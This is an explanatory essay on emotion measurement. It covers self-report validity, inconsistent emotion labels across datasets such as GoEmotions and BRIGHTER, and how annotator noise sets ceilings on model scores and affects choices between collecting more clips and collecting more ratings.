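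Many researchers, whatever their theory of emotion, treat people as the final authority on their own feelings. Cloos and colleagues write that self-report remains the most popular way to measure feelings because they are subjective and have no objective or physiological marker. This position is strong because, if every instrument indicated calm but a woman sincerely insisted that she was terrified, most people would conclude that the instruments had missed something.

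Someone can be the authority on a feeling and still report it imprecisely. When people give different answers to the same question seconds apart, it is more plausible that they know how they feel but are imprecise when they turn the feeling into a number than that their feelings changed each time. If every rating were correct by definition, all of those differences would have to be real changes of feeling. Someone can also be right that they are upset but choose a poor word for it, such as "angry" for what they would, on reflection, call hurt.

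The authority of self-report is a reason to prefer the speaker's label when the question is what the speaker felt, but the label still needs to be tested.

### Bodily signals and behaviour

The obvious test is whether self-reports correlate with what people's bodies and faces do. Even accurate reports may correlate only modestly with expressions, as the figure for scowling shows. Suppose a man reports his anger with perfect accuracy at 1,000 moments. He is angry at 100 of them and scowls at 35 of those. He also scowls at 45 of the other 900, perhaps because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes. The correlation between his reports and his scowls is only about 0.33.

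| | Scowling | Not scowling |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 35 | 65 |
| Not angry | 45 | 855 |

The correlation between one man's anger and his scowling is 0.33, although his reports contain no error and a camera could have caught every scowl. More than half of his scowls occur when he is not angry, so a model that labeled every scowl "anger" would be wrong more often than right. The error would come from assuming that scowling means anger.

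Bodily signals have even more causes unrelated to emotion. Suppose a person's feelings account for a tenth of the variance in their heart rate during a day, and movement, posture and coffee account for the rest. Perfect measures of both would correlate at √0.10, or 0.32. With a reliability of 0.73 for the self-report and 0.80 for the heart rate, the attenuation formula lowers this to 0.32 × √(0.73 × 0.80), or about 0.24. A researcher who expected heart rate to track feelings closely might conclude from 0.24 that people don't know what they feel, even though the self-report measures their feelings well.

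Psychophysiologists also use signals that depend less on exercise. *The (mis)measure of emotion through psychophysiology*, a 2018 post from a laboratory at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes two reflexes set off by a short, loud noise. One is the startle blink, which is measured under the eye and reflects a defensive, negative state. The other is a tiny movement of a muscle behind the ear. According to the post, the field has measured emotion badly with these reflexes. Bodily measures therefore need validating too, and disagreement with one does not automatically count against a self-report.

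A weak correlation between self-reports and another measure is a serious problem for the self-reports when both are reliable and a well-supported theory predicts a strong correlation. A strong correlation can also mislead. Fear and excitement both raise heart rate, so a high correlation between heart rate and reported fear would be convergent but not discriminant evidence. Heart rate would support the reports as a measure of fear in particular only if it correlated more strongly with reported fear than with reported excitement.

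### The questions psychologists ask

The value of self-reports also depends on the quality of the questions. Weidman and colleagues reviewed 751 studies published between 2001 and 2011 in *Emotion*, a leading journal in the field. Of these, 147 used self-reports to measure specific emotions that people were feeling at that moment. They included 356 such measurements, covering 65 supposedly different emotions.

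In 69% of the measurements, the researchers made up the questions for that study, without reference to earlier work or any systematic development. They used an established scale unchanged in only 12%. In 58%, they asked a single question. When they asked several, they reported internal consistency less than half the time. The average reported figure was a respectable 0.84, but researchers with poor figures may have been less inclined to publish them.

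The review's title refers to two fallacies about names. The **jingle fallacy** is the assumption that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. Researchers measured anger with 19 different scales. One combined "angry", "infuriated" and "outraged", and another combined "angry", "aggressive" and "annoyed". The **jangle fallacy** is the assumption that two measures with different names measure different things. Researchers used "afraid", "scared" and "worried" to measure fear in some studies and anxiety in others, although work on brain activity, facial expressions and startle responses suggests that fear and anxiety differ. Researchers had used 44% of the 125 single words in the scales to measure more than one emotion.

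The measurements could be valid despite the overlapping words. Emotions may really overlap, and two differently worded anger scales might correlate almost perfectly if the same people completed both. According to the review, hardly anyone had checked. A standard instrument can reduce the number of scales in use. Researchers measured anxiety more often than anger but with only 10 scales, largely because they had an established questionnaire for it.

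### Comparing ways of asking

Cloos and colleagues carried out the kind of check that was missing, for pleasant and unpleasant feelings in general. They registered their analyses in advance and sent 153 Dutch-speaking people, mostly young adults, ten phone surveys a day for two weeks. Each survey had 28 questions about feelings and two about recent events. They compared 14 ways of scoring the answers. Six used a single broad question each, such as "How positive do you feel right now?", and eight combined answers about specific emotions, for instance by averaging them or taking the highest.

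They judged each score by three criteria:

- **Variability:** feelings fluctuate, so a good score should vary within each person.
- **Sensitivity to events:** it should go up or down with the pleasantness or unpleasantness of what has just happened.
- **Links to lasting characteristics:** people's average scores should be related to depression, and the size of their ups and downs to neuroticism, a tendency towards changeable and negative moods.

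The single questions did best overall. Events explained 7% to 19% of the variation in a person's scores, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.26 to 0.44. The most sensitive questions used scales that started at no positive (or negative) emotion, while other scales started at "neutral". Averaging many emotions, the usual practice, did comparatively badly. One reason may be that a furious person who is not sad, ashamed or tired gets a moderate average.

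The variability criterion needs care because random error also makes answers vary. If people tapped the slider at random, nearly all the variance would be within persons and the question would look excellent by this criterion. The researchers therefore separated out the variation between each person's days, which random slips should hardly affect. The single questions did better on that measure too.

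A harder problem is that all the evidence comes from questionnaires. Participants rated their feelings and then, in the same survey, the intensity of recent events, so a bad mood could have biased both ratings. Depression and neuroticism were also self-reported. Campbell and Fiske would have asked for a second method, such as a friend's account of the day's events.

For emotion AI, the study supports asking speakers for a single valence rating, as in MuSE, more than asking them to choose between "angry" and "afraid". The researchers also tested questions about specific emotions and found that none consistently beat the broad ones. But the three criteria were about how good or bad people felt, so a question about anger that actually measured sadness could have met all of them. The result therefore does not contradict Weidman and colleagues, who worried that one word cannot capture a particular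 emotion but accepted short measures for surveys that interrupt people many times.

### Whether "fear" means the same in different datasets

The jingle fallacy also affects emotion models. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) compared English labels from GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and the film-subtitle dataset XED. They trained a language model with a separate output for each dataset, so each text received three fear scores, each based on what that dataset's annotators had called fear.

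On 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, the output trained on BRIGHTER classified 70.8% as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions classified only 7.6% as fearful. Yet the two ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Depending on the training data, a public health team tracking fear during an epidemic could report that most people were afraid or that hardly anyone was, and still identify the same week as the worst.

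A constant shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of fear to the probability of no fear, can produce this pattern. Suppose one output gives two texts probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60. Subtracting 3 from the log-odds of each gives 0.31 and 0.07. The order is the same, but with a cut-off of 0.50 the number of texts labelled fearful falls from two to none. Much of the shift arises because fear is more common in some datasets' labels than in others, and a model's probabilities reflect how common it was in the training labels. Correcting for this difference in frequency alone reduced the average gap between the outputs from 0.19 to 0.10 across 30 comparisons covering five emotions.

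No such correction works for surprise. On the BRIGHTER texts, the surprise outputs trained on XED and BRIGHTER had a rank correlation of only 0.33. The XED output ranked one text, by someone with a black eye who is happy to have won, above 77% of the others, while the BRIGHTER output ranked it above only 5%. The annotators' labels suggest that the model is not the only source of this disagreement. BRIGHTER's annotators had marked surprise in 64% of the texts that the BRIGHTER output ranked in the top quarter and the XED output ranked in the bottom quarter. They had marked it in 4% of the texts that the XED output ranked in the top quarter and the BRIGHTER output ranked in the bottom quarter.

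Differences like these can reverse a conclusion. Öhman and Koufakou applied the models to two collections of tweets, from 2016 and 2017, that were not in any of the three datasets. The model trained on BRIGHTER detected more surprise in the 2016 tweets, and the one trained on XED detected more in the 2017 tweets, even after the scores were converted to ranks. Human labels for the tweets barely differed between the years, so they could not show which model was right.

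Models also transferred poorly between datasets. The researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on the other two. Compared with a model trained on the target dataset, these models were on average 55% less able to tell emotional texts from others, and 82% less able for surprise. The cause is unclear because Reddit comments, film subtitles and other social media posts differ in subject matter as well as in the instructions annotators received. It is also unclear which dataset's "fear" label is closest to what writers felt, since neither GoEmotions nor BRIGHTER has the writers' own labels.

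### When the summary changes the conclusion

The meaning of a label can depend on how researchers summarise it, even within one dataset. In *Robust to Which Measure?*, Kim (2026) analysed 351,734 stories that people had written about their relationships to test whether more complex stories are also more emotional. He first measured emotion by adding up the positive and negative signals in a story's sentences and taking the absolute value of the total. The correlation with complexity was close to zero (−0.061).

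Positive and negative sentences cancel out in this measure. Suppose a story about a reconciliation has four sentences with valences of 0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, and a story about a pleasant lunch has four sentences at 0.2. The net valence is 0 for the reconciliation and 0.2 for the lunch, so the lunch appears more emotional. Kim therefore tried two measures that do not cancel:

mean absolute valence = mean of |v|

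root-mean-square valence = √(mean of v²)

Here v is the valence of one sentence. The mean absolute valence and the root-mean-square are both 0.8 for the reconciliation and 0.2 for the lunch. The root-mean-square gives more weight to the strongest sentences. The correlation with complexity rose to 0.186 for the mean absolute valence and 0.220 for the root-mean-square.

These effects are still small, explaining 3.5% and 4.8% of the variance, but their sign has changed, and so has the answer to the original question. Complex stories may also mix good and bad moments more often, in which case the two would cancel out and hide emotion in the stories where Kim was looking for it. None of the three measures is wrong. Net valence suits the question of whether a relationship is going well overall, and the other two suit the question of how emotional the telling is. Researchers face the same choice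 when they reduce a long conversation to a single valence label, since an average near the middle can mean a calm talk or a quarrel followed by laughter.

### The evidence behind GoEmotions

Dataset builders rarely report tests of this kind. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded which kinds of validity evidence appeared in 17 influential language technology papers that propose measures of social or psychological concepts. The GoEmotions paper was one of them.

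| Kind of evidence | Papers with full evidence | Partial | None | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 | Full |
| Convergent | 1 | 12 | 4 | Partial |
| Discriminant | 0 | 11 | 6 | None |
| Predictive | 1 | 3 | 13 | None |

GoEmotions received full marks for reliability because Demszky and colleagues reported chance-corrected agreement between raters. It received partial marks for convergent evidence because models trained on it also did reasonably well on other emotion datasets. Li, Yu and colleagues use "discriminant evidence" to mean tests of whether the labels do more than track a comment's topic, style or length. Predictive evidence would show that the labels predict something outside the dataset, such as whether an angry commenter leaves the forum.

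"None" means that the GoEmotions paper reports no such test, though the labels might pass one. The audit acknowledges that sorting papers into three grades is crude and that independent coding by two people would have made the grades more reliable. Even so, a few disputed grades could not explain the large difference between the top row of the table and the bottom two.

The same researchers then tried a discriminant test on GoEmotions, using gratitude. They trained a program to estimate how likely a comment was to be labeled "gratitude", then measured how much of the variance in its scores they could predict from simpler features. Length and style, including exclamation marks, accounted for 2%, while topic features derived from the words in each comment accounted for 78%.

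This result is less serious than it looks because gratitude is a special case. People express it with a few fixed words, so any feature that registers "thanks" will predict the score, whether or not the score measures gratitude. Adding the program's score to the simple features also raised the chance of ranking a randomly chosen grateful comment above a randomly chosen other one from 0.966 to 0.983.

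Its mistakes are more informative. For example, it wrongly scored a comment as grateful when the comment thanked somebody but also called them ungrateful. A stronger discriminant test would compare sincere thanks with sarcastic thanks, which can use the same words to express different emotions. Even a perfect score on that test would show only that it recognizes gratitude as readers perceive it, and Labat and colleagues found that annotators often see gratitude that customers do not report.

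## Simulations and model tests of the ceiling set by noisy labels

Random error in the labels limits a model's score even when the labels measure the right emotion. Many researchers assume that limit equals the agreement between two annotators. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a study of tweets in several languages, is that annotator agreement approximates the best score a classifier can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same claim in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors.

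The claim affects how researchers spend their money. If agreement were the limit, a model that reached it could not improve further on that dataset. Richie and colleagues cite Felix Hill and two co-authors, who published a new set of word-similarity ratings in 2015 because models had already matched the agreement between annotators on the older sets. If the real limit is higher, the older sets could still have distinguished good models from better ones.

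### Three reference values

Agreement between two raters is low partly because both make errors. The average of several raters contains much less error, so a model tested against that average can score higher than the raters do against each other.

Suppose two listeners' valence ratings correlate at 0.40. That is the reliability of one rating, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.77 for the mean of five. Three reference values follow, where rel(k) is the reliability of the mean of k ratings:

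one rater against another = rel(1) = 0.40

a model as noisy as one rater, against the mean of five = √(rel(1) × rel(5)) = 0.55

a perfect model, against the mean of five = √rel(5) = 0.88

A "perfect" model here returns the true score of every clip. A researcher who took 0.40 as the ceiling would stop work on a model that scored 0.40 against the five-rater mean, although one extra listener would score higher and a perfect model would score more than twice as high.

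The middle value, 0.55, is easy to overestimate. Correlating one of the five listeners with the mean of all five gives 0.72, because that mean includes the listener's own error. A model as good as a person would then seem far worse. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) avoids this by correlating each rater with the mean of the others. It compares language models with that figure and with the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings, which estimates the score of a perfect model.

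### Essay scores

Uto derived the same three values for AI systems that mark essays. Researchers usually score these systems with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves almost exactly like CCC, and the two differed by 0.005 on average in a simulation with varying noise.

To test the formulas, Uto generated 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10 and added random errors to produce two raters' marks. Uto then compared the true scores, which stand in for a perfect model's predictions, with the average mark, and repeated this 100 times at each of five noise levels. With errors of about a quarter of a point, the agreement between raters, the perfect model's score and the ceiling calculated by formula were all about 0.99, so it hardly mattered which one a researcher used as the ceiling.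 With errors of about three points, the two raters agreed at 0.48, while a perfect model scored 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.81 calculated from the raters' marks alone.

Uto then calculated the values for two real collections, each with two raters per essay. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, marked on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. ASAP contains answers to eight essay questions. The table shows averages over the six ELLIPSE traits and the eight ASAP questions.

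| | Uto's noisiest simulation | ELLIPSE | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater against another | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Model as noisy as one rater | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Perfect model | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Best published model in the comparison | | 0.69 | 0.82 |

On both collections, the best model scored higher than the agreement between raters and at least as high as one more rater would have, but below the ceiling. The comparison is approximate because the published models used somewhat different test data or target scores. The gap between the top and third rows is widest where the raters are noisiest, and the rater noise in most emotion datasets is closer to that in ELLIPSE than in ASAP.

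### Simulated annotators and real systems

Richie and colleagues used yes-or-no labels to test the common claim that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In their simplest simulation, each item was a single number, and two annotators were more likely to label it positive the higher the number was. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator. The researchers then compared its predictions with both annotators' labels on 100 new items, and repeated the whole simulation 100 times. On average, the model's F1 against an annotator was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16.

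The model outscored the annotators because it always chose the more likely label, while they sometimes chose the other one. If annotators call an item positive 70% of the time, two of them agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model that always answers "positive" agrees with either of them 70% of the time.

Both simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they could equally be one person labeling the test items twice. A model can therefore match a person's label better than that person's own second label does.

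In further simulations the researchers made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for a positive label, hid some of the relevant information from the model, and made the model's predictions random too. The model beat the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. It lost mostly when it both lacked information and answered randomly. Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The researchers chose how much information to hide so that both outcomes would occur, so the count of 46 does not estimate how often real models win. A more relevant result is the model's win in a fairly realistic case, where the kappa between annotators was 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly and the model lacked a little information.

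Real systems had already exceeded the supposed limit. According to Richie and colleagues, Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen reported in 2017 that neither they nor a professional literature search service could find evidence for the limit. They did find six papers describing 20 systems that had beaten it, on tasks from recognising medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies. These examples refute a strict limit, but they do not show how common such systems are.

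Such a comparison is fair only if both scores use the same measure, but researchers often report kappa for annotators and F1 for models. In the first simulation, the annotators' labels gave a kappa of 0.16 and an F1 of 0.58. A model with an F1 of 0.50 would have seemed to beat the annotators easily if its F1 were compared with their kappa, while doing worse than them on F1.

Agreement between annotators does partly predict how well a model will do. Across the 100 runs of the first simulation, it correlated at 0.48 with the model's score. *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese clinical notes, quotes Roberts and colleagues, who describe agreement as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is" rather than as an upper bound.

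### The ceiling for CCC

The square root of the label's reliability is also the highest CCC a model can reach, but returning the true scores does not reach it. Random error spreads the labels out, so true scores vary less than the labels do, and CCC penalises the difference. If the labels have a reliability of rel, the CCC between the true scores and the labels is

2 × rel / (1 + rel)

When the labels have a reliability of 0.40, a model that outputs the true scores exactly has a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.57 with the labels. Stretching its outputs away from their mean by a factor of 1 / √0.40, or 1.58, matches their spread to that of the labels and raises the CCC to √0.40, or 0.63. But the stretched outputs are worse estimates of the true scores, because their CCC with the true scores is 0.90 instead of 1.

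CCC can therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when every label error is random. The problem shrinks as reliability rises. For a five-rater mean with a reliability of 0.77, the two scores are 0.87 and 0.88. The problem matters most for single-rating labels, which include nearly all self-reports.

### The ceiling for categories

The three reference values have equivalents for emotion categories. Suppose 70% of all listeners would label each clip in a set "angry" and the other 30% would label it "not angry". Two listeners would then agree on 58% of the clips, and a listener outside a panel of five would match the panel's majority vote on 63%. A model that always gives the answer most listeners would give would match the panel's vote on 84%.

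In a real dataset nobody knows the 70%. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, work backwards from agreement to how accurate annotators can be, on the assumption that each item has one correct label. Two annotators certainly agree whenever both are correct. If one annotator's being correct makes it no less likely that the other is, then

agreement ≥ accuracy of the first annotator × accuracy of the second

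and the annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. Agreement here means the plain share of matching labels, not kappa. If listeners agree on 64% of clips, their accuracy is at most 80%. It may well be lower, because listeners can also agree by making the same mistake. With only two categories and independent mistakes, 64% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 76%.

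Xu and colleagues also show that the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the combined human label. This holds if, when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. If the model's minimum accuracy exceeds the annotators' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

The researchers checked their assumptions on 100 images whose most common colour or shape they knew, and the assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results on sentiment in text. With five categories, from very negative to very positive, annotators agreed on about 44% of the sentences, so their accuracy was at most about 66%. The best model matched the combined label on 59.1%, which is well above the agreement between annotators but too low to show that it was more accurate than they were.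 With two categories, the annotators' accuracy was at most 93.9% and the best model matched 97.1% of the combined labels, but with 1,821 test sentences the researchers were only 62% confident that the model was more accurate.

The assumption about the model is doubtful for felt emotion. A model trained on listeners' labels also learns their shared mistakes. When listeners hear gratitude in a polite "thank you" from a customer who did not feel grateful, the model will probably label it as gratitude too, and its agreement with the listeners will overstate its accuracy about what the customer felt.

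Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, drop the assumption of a single correct label. They estimate how often people contradict themselves from questions that the same annotator answered more than once. After removing those inconsistencies, they compare each prediction with every annotator's usual answer instead of the majority vote. They report ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Published models reached 0.95 at detecting toxic online comments, but under this comparison even a classifier that predicted every majority label perfectly would score only 0.73.

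The ceiling of 0.73 is lower because it comes from lasting disagreement between people, which more ratings would not average out. An emotion classifier that must label each clip with one word faces the same limit if its users hear the clip differently.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model can exceed the ceiling if its errors resemble those in the labels. Write the model's output as T + E_M and the label as T + E_Y, where T is the quantity the model is supposed to measure. Then

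corr(model, label) = (var(T) + cov(E_M, E_Y)) / (sd(model) × sd(label))

The ceiling assumes that the errors have zero covariance. A positive covariance raises the score even though the model predicts T no better.

If half the variance in a set of self-reports comes from real feeling, a quarter from rating habits and a quarter from random slips, a model that detects every feeling perfectly will have a correlation of 0.71 with them. A model that also recognises each speaker, and has learned from earlier ratings who marks high and who marks low, will reach 0.87, even though its output is a worse measure of feeling because it includes those habits. A score of 0.80 on this dataset would therefore be evidence that a model had learned something other than how people feel.

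Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, cite two findings by Dennis Reidsma and co-authors that fit this account. A classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with new labels from that annotator than with labels from another. When an annotator overused one category, a classifier that had learned the same preference got an inflated score, because some of its matches came from the shared preference.

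Testing on speakers absent from the training data prevents a model from benefiting by recognising individuals, but it can still benefit from reporting habits that whole groups share. If women remember stronger emotions than men partly because they believe they are more emotional, a model that can tell women's voices from men's could score higher even on new speakers by predicting stronger emotions for women. It would help to check whether the model's errors differ between groups in the direction of the suspected bias, but this requires a measure of feeling without that bias, such as ratings made while the emotion is felt.

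A model may also score slightly above the ceiling because the ceiling was set too low. Researchers estimate reliability from samples, and some methods give only a lower bound. Before suspecting a problem with the model, they should check whether the upper end of the reliability estimate gives a ceiling at least as high as the model's score.

### The ceiling for self-reports

The ceiling for a self-report label is the square root of the reliability of the person's own rating. Emotion datasets rarely report this reliability, and agreement among listeners cannot replace it. If it were 0.73, as in the diary studies, the ceiling would be about 0.85.

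Models predict the speakers' own valence ratings in MuSE at a CCC of only about 0.3, which is too low for random error alone to explain. For the ceiling to be 0.30, reliability would have to be 0.09, meaning 91% of the variance in the students' answers was noise. The highest estimates of noise from daily life are around 50%, which would still leave a ceiling of 0.71, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.73.

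Reliability depends on how much the students' feelings varied. If nearly all of them felt much the same throughout, even careful ratings would have low reliability. A retest on a few dozen students would settle this.

The calculation also treats the CCC as if it were a correlation. If a model's outputs have half the standard deviation of the labels, and their mean is one label standard deviation from the labels' mean, a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a CCC of only 0.27. Models trained on another corpus are especially likely to have the wrong mean or spread, so a simple adjustment of scale may close part of the gap. Researchers can check this by reporting the Pearson correlation beside the CCC.

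If reliability is 0.73 and the correlation really is 0.30, the model's outputs correlate with the speakers' true scores at 0.30 / 0.85, or 0.35. This figure may be low because the recordings contain little information about what the speakers felt, so it does not show that the model is poor.

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities for medical predictions by comparing the estimated best score that any model could reach from the recorded variables with the best score that a model achieves. For predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital, the estimated limit was 62.3% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients who returned and those who did not), and the best model reached 62.2%. A better model would have gained almost nothing, so only better records could help. For predicting diabetes itself, questionnaires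 and physical measurements each had a limit of about 71%, and combining them raised it to 76%.

The same analysis of MuSE would show whether to improve the models or to add information, such as what the student had been through that day. But the method needs a lot of data, and MuSE has only 273 rated answers. When Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on shuffled labels, where the correct answer is 50%, it overestimated by 0.5 percentage points with 253,680 people and by 3.1 points with 10,219.

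A study of pedestrian routing is a clearer case of a low score that noise cannot explain, because the researchers measured the noise. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates from street photographs how safe a place feels to pedestrians. The researchers collected 3,669 local ratings of 494 images. The ratings were consistent enough for a ceiling of 0.737, but the system scored 0.262, so collecting more ratings would not have fixed the low score.

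### Comparing two models

Random label error unrelated to the models' outputs lowers every model's correlation by the same factor. If one model correlates with the true scores at 0.60 and another at 0.50, labels with a reliability of 0.40 reduce these correlations to 0.38 and 0.32. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so a small test set is more likely to put the models in the wrong order by chance. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1 / 0.40, or 2.5, times as many clips as with perfect labels.

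The same happens with two categories. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 80% and 70% appear as 68% and 62%.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculated how large a gap between two algorithms' scores label noise alone can produce. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and guess on hard ones, so they agree on some hard items by chance. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, which gives a kappa of 0.80 if both categories are equally common. Researchers might keep those 900 as a clean test set, but up to 125 of the labels could be guesses. Two algorithms that are equally good on the easy items could then differ by as many as 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test set, through chance. This bound is conservative, and a normal approximation would give a figure closer to 16.

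When more annotators label each item, the labels they all agree on are less likely to be guesses. If five people label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, kappa is only about 0.64, but at most about 5% of the 660 are likely to be guesses. But the agreed items are easier than average, so a test on them cannot show which model handles ambiguous speech better.

If one model shares the labels' errors, as the model that recognises speakers does, a larger test set cannot correct the ranking and only makes the wrong result more certain.

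### More clips or more ratings

With a budget for 5,000 ratings, a research team could collect one for each of 5,000 clips or five for each of 1,000. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers is to collect a single label for each of as many items as possible. This contradicts the common practice of collecting several labels per item and taking a majority vote.

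The result is similar for correlations. The evidence for telling two models apart grows roughly with the number of clips multiplied by the reliability of their labels. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.40, 5,000 clips with one rating each provide about as much evidence as 2,000 perfectly labelled clips (5,000 × 0.40). Averaging five ratings per clip raises the reliability to 0.77, but 1,000 such clips provide only about as much evidence as 770 perfectly labelled ones. Single ratings of more clips do better because each new clip tests both models again, whereas extra ratings of the same clip bring diminishing returns.

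Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a different conclusion for some measures. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including ratings of how toxic or offensive online posts are, and used the distributions to simulate test sets of any size. They also simulated two models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters and one that was a distorted copy, and counted how often a test found a significant difference.

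For mean absolute error (the average distance between the model's answer and the raters' mean), collecting more ratings per item worked better, in some cases as many as 100. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item. For the share of items on which one model came closer than the other, collecting more items worked better.

The difference arises because noise in the labels can hide a small model error almost completely when the score is an absolute distance. For example, one model might always return the true score and another might always be half a point too high. If each label is a single rating with a typical error of one point, the models' mean absolute errors are 0.80 and 0.90. If each label averages 25 ratings, they are 0.16 and 0.50. In this example, 100 clips with 25 ratings each separate the two models more clearly than 2,500 clips with one rating each.

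The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of extra ratings. Each simulated model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, and averaging those answers removed some of the model's own randomness. A model that gives one fixed answer per clip would not gain from this averaging. The researchers also treated ratings of different items as unrelated, although in practice the same person rates many items and brings the same habits to each.

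Neither result covers CCC, the usual score for valence and activation. Labels from single ratings are more spread out, which makes CCC favour models with exaggerated outputs. This is a reason to collect several ratings per clip or to compare models by Pearson correlation. Clips from the same speaker are not independent tests, so a hundred clips from each of 28 students provide far less evidence about new speakers than one clip from each of 2,800 people.

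For self-reports, a second answer is useful mainly for estimating the size of the error, and so the ceiling. A team could ask for a single answer most of the time and repeat the question for a random subset. If the true reliability were 0.73, an estimate from 200 pairs of answers would usually fall between about 0.66 and 0.79, which would put the estimated ceiling between about 0.81 and 0.89.
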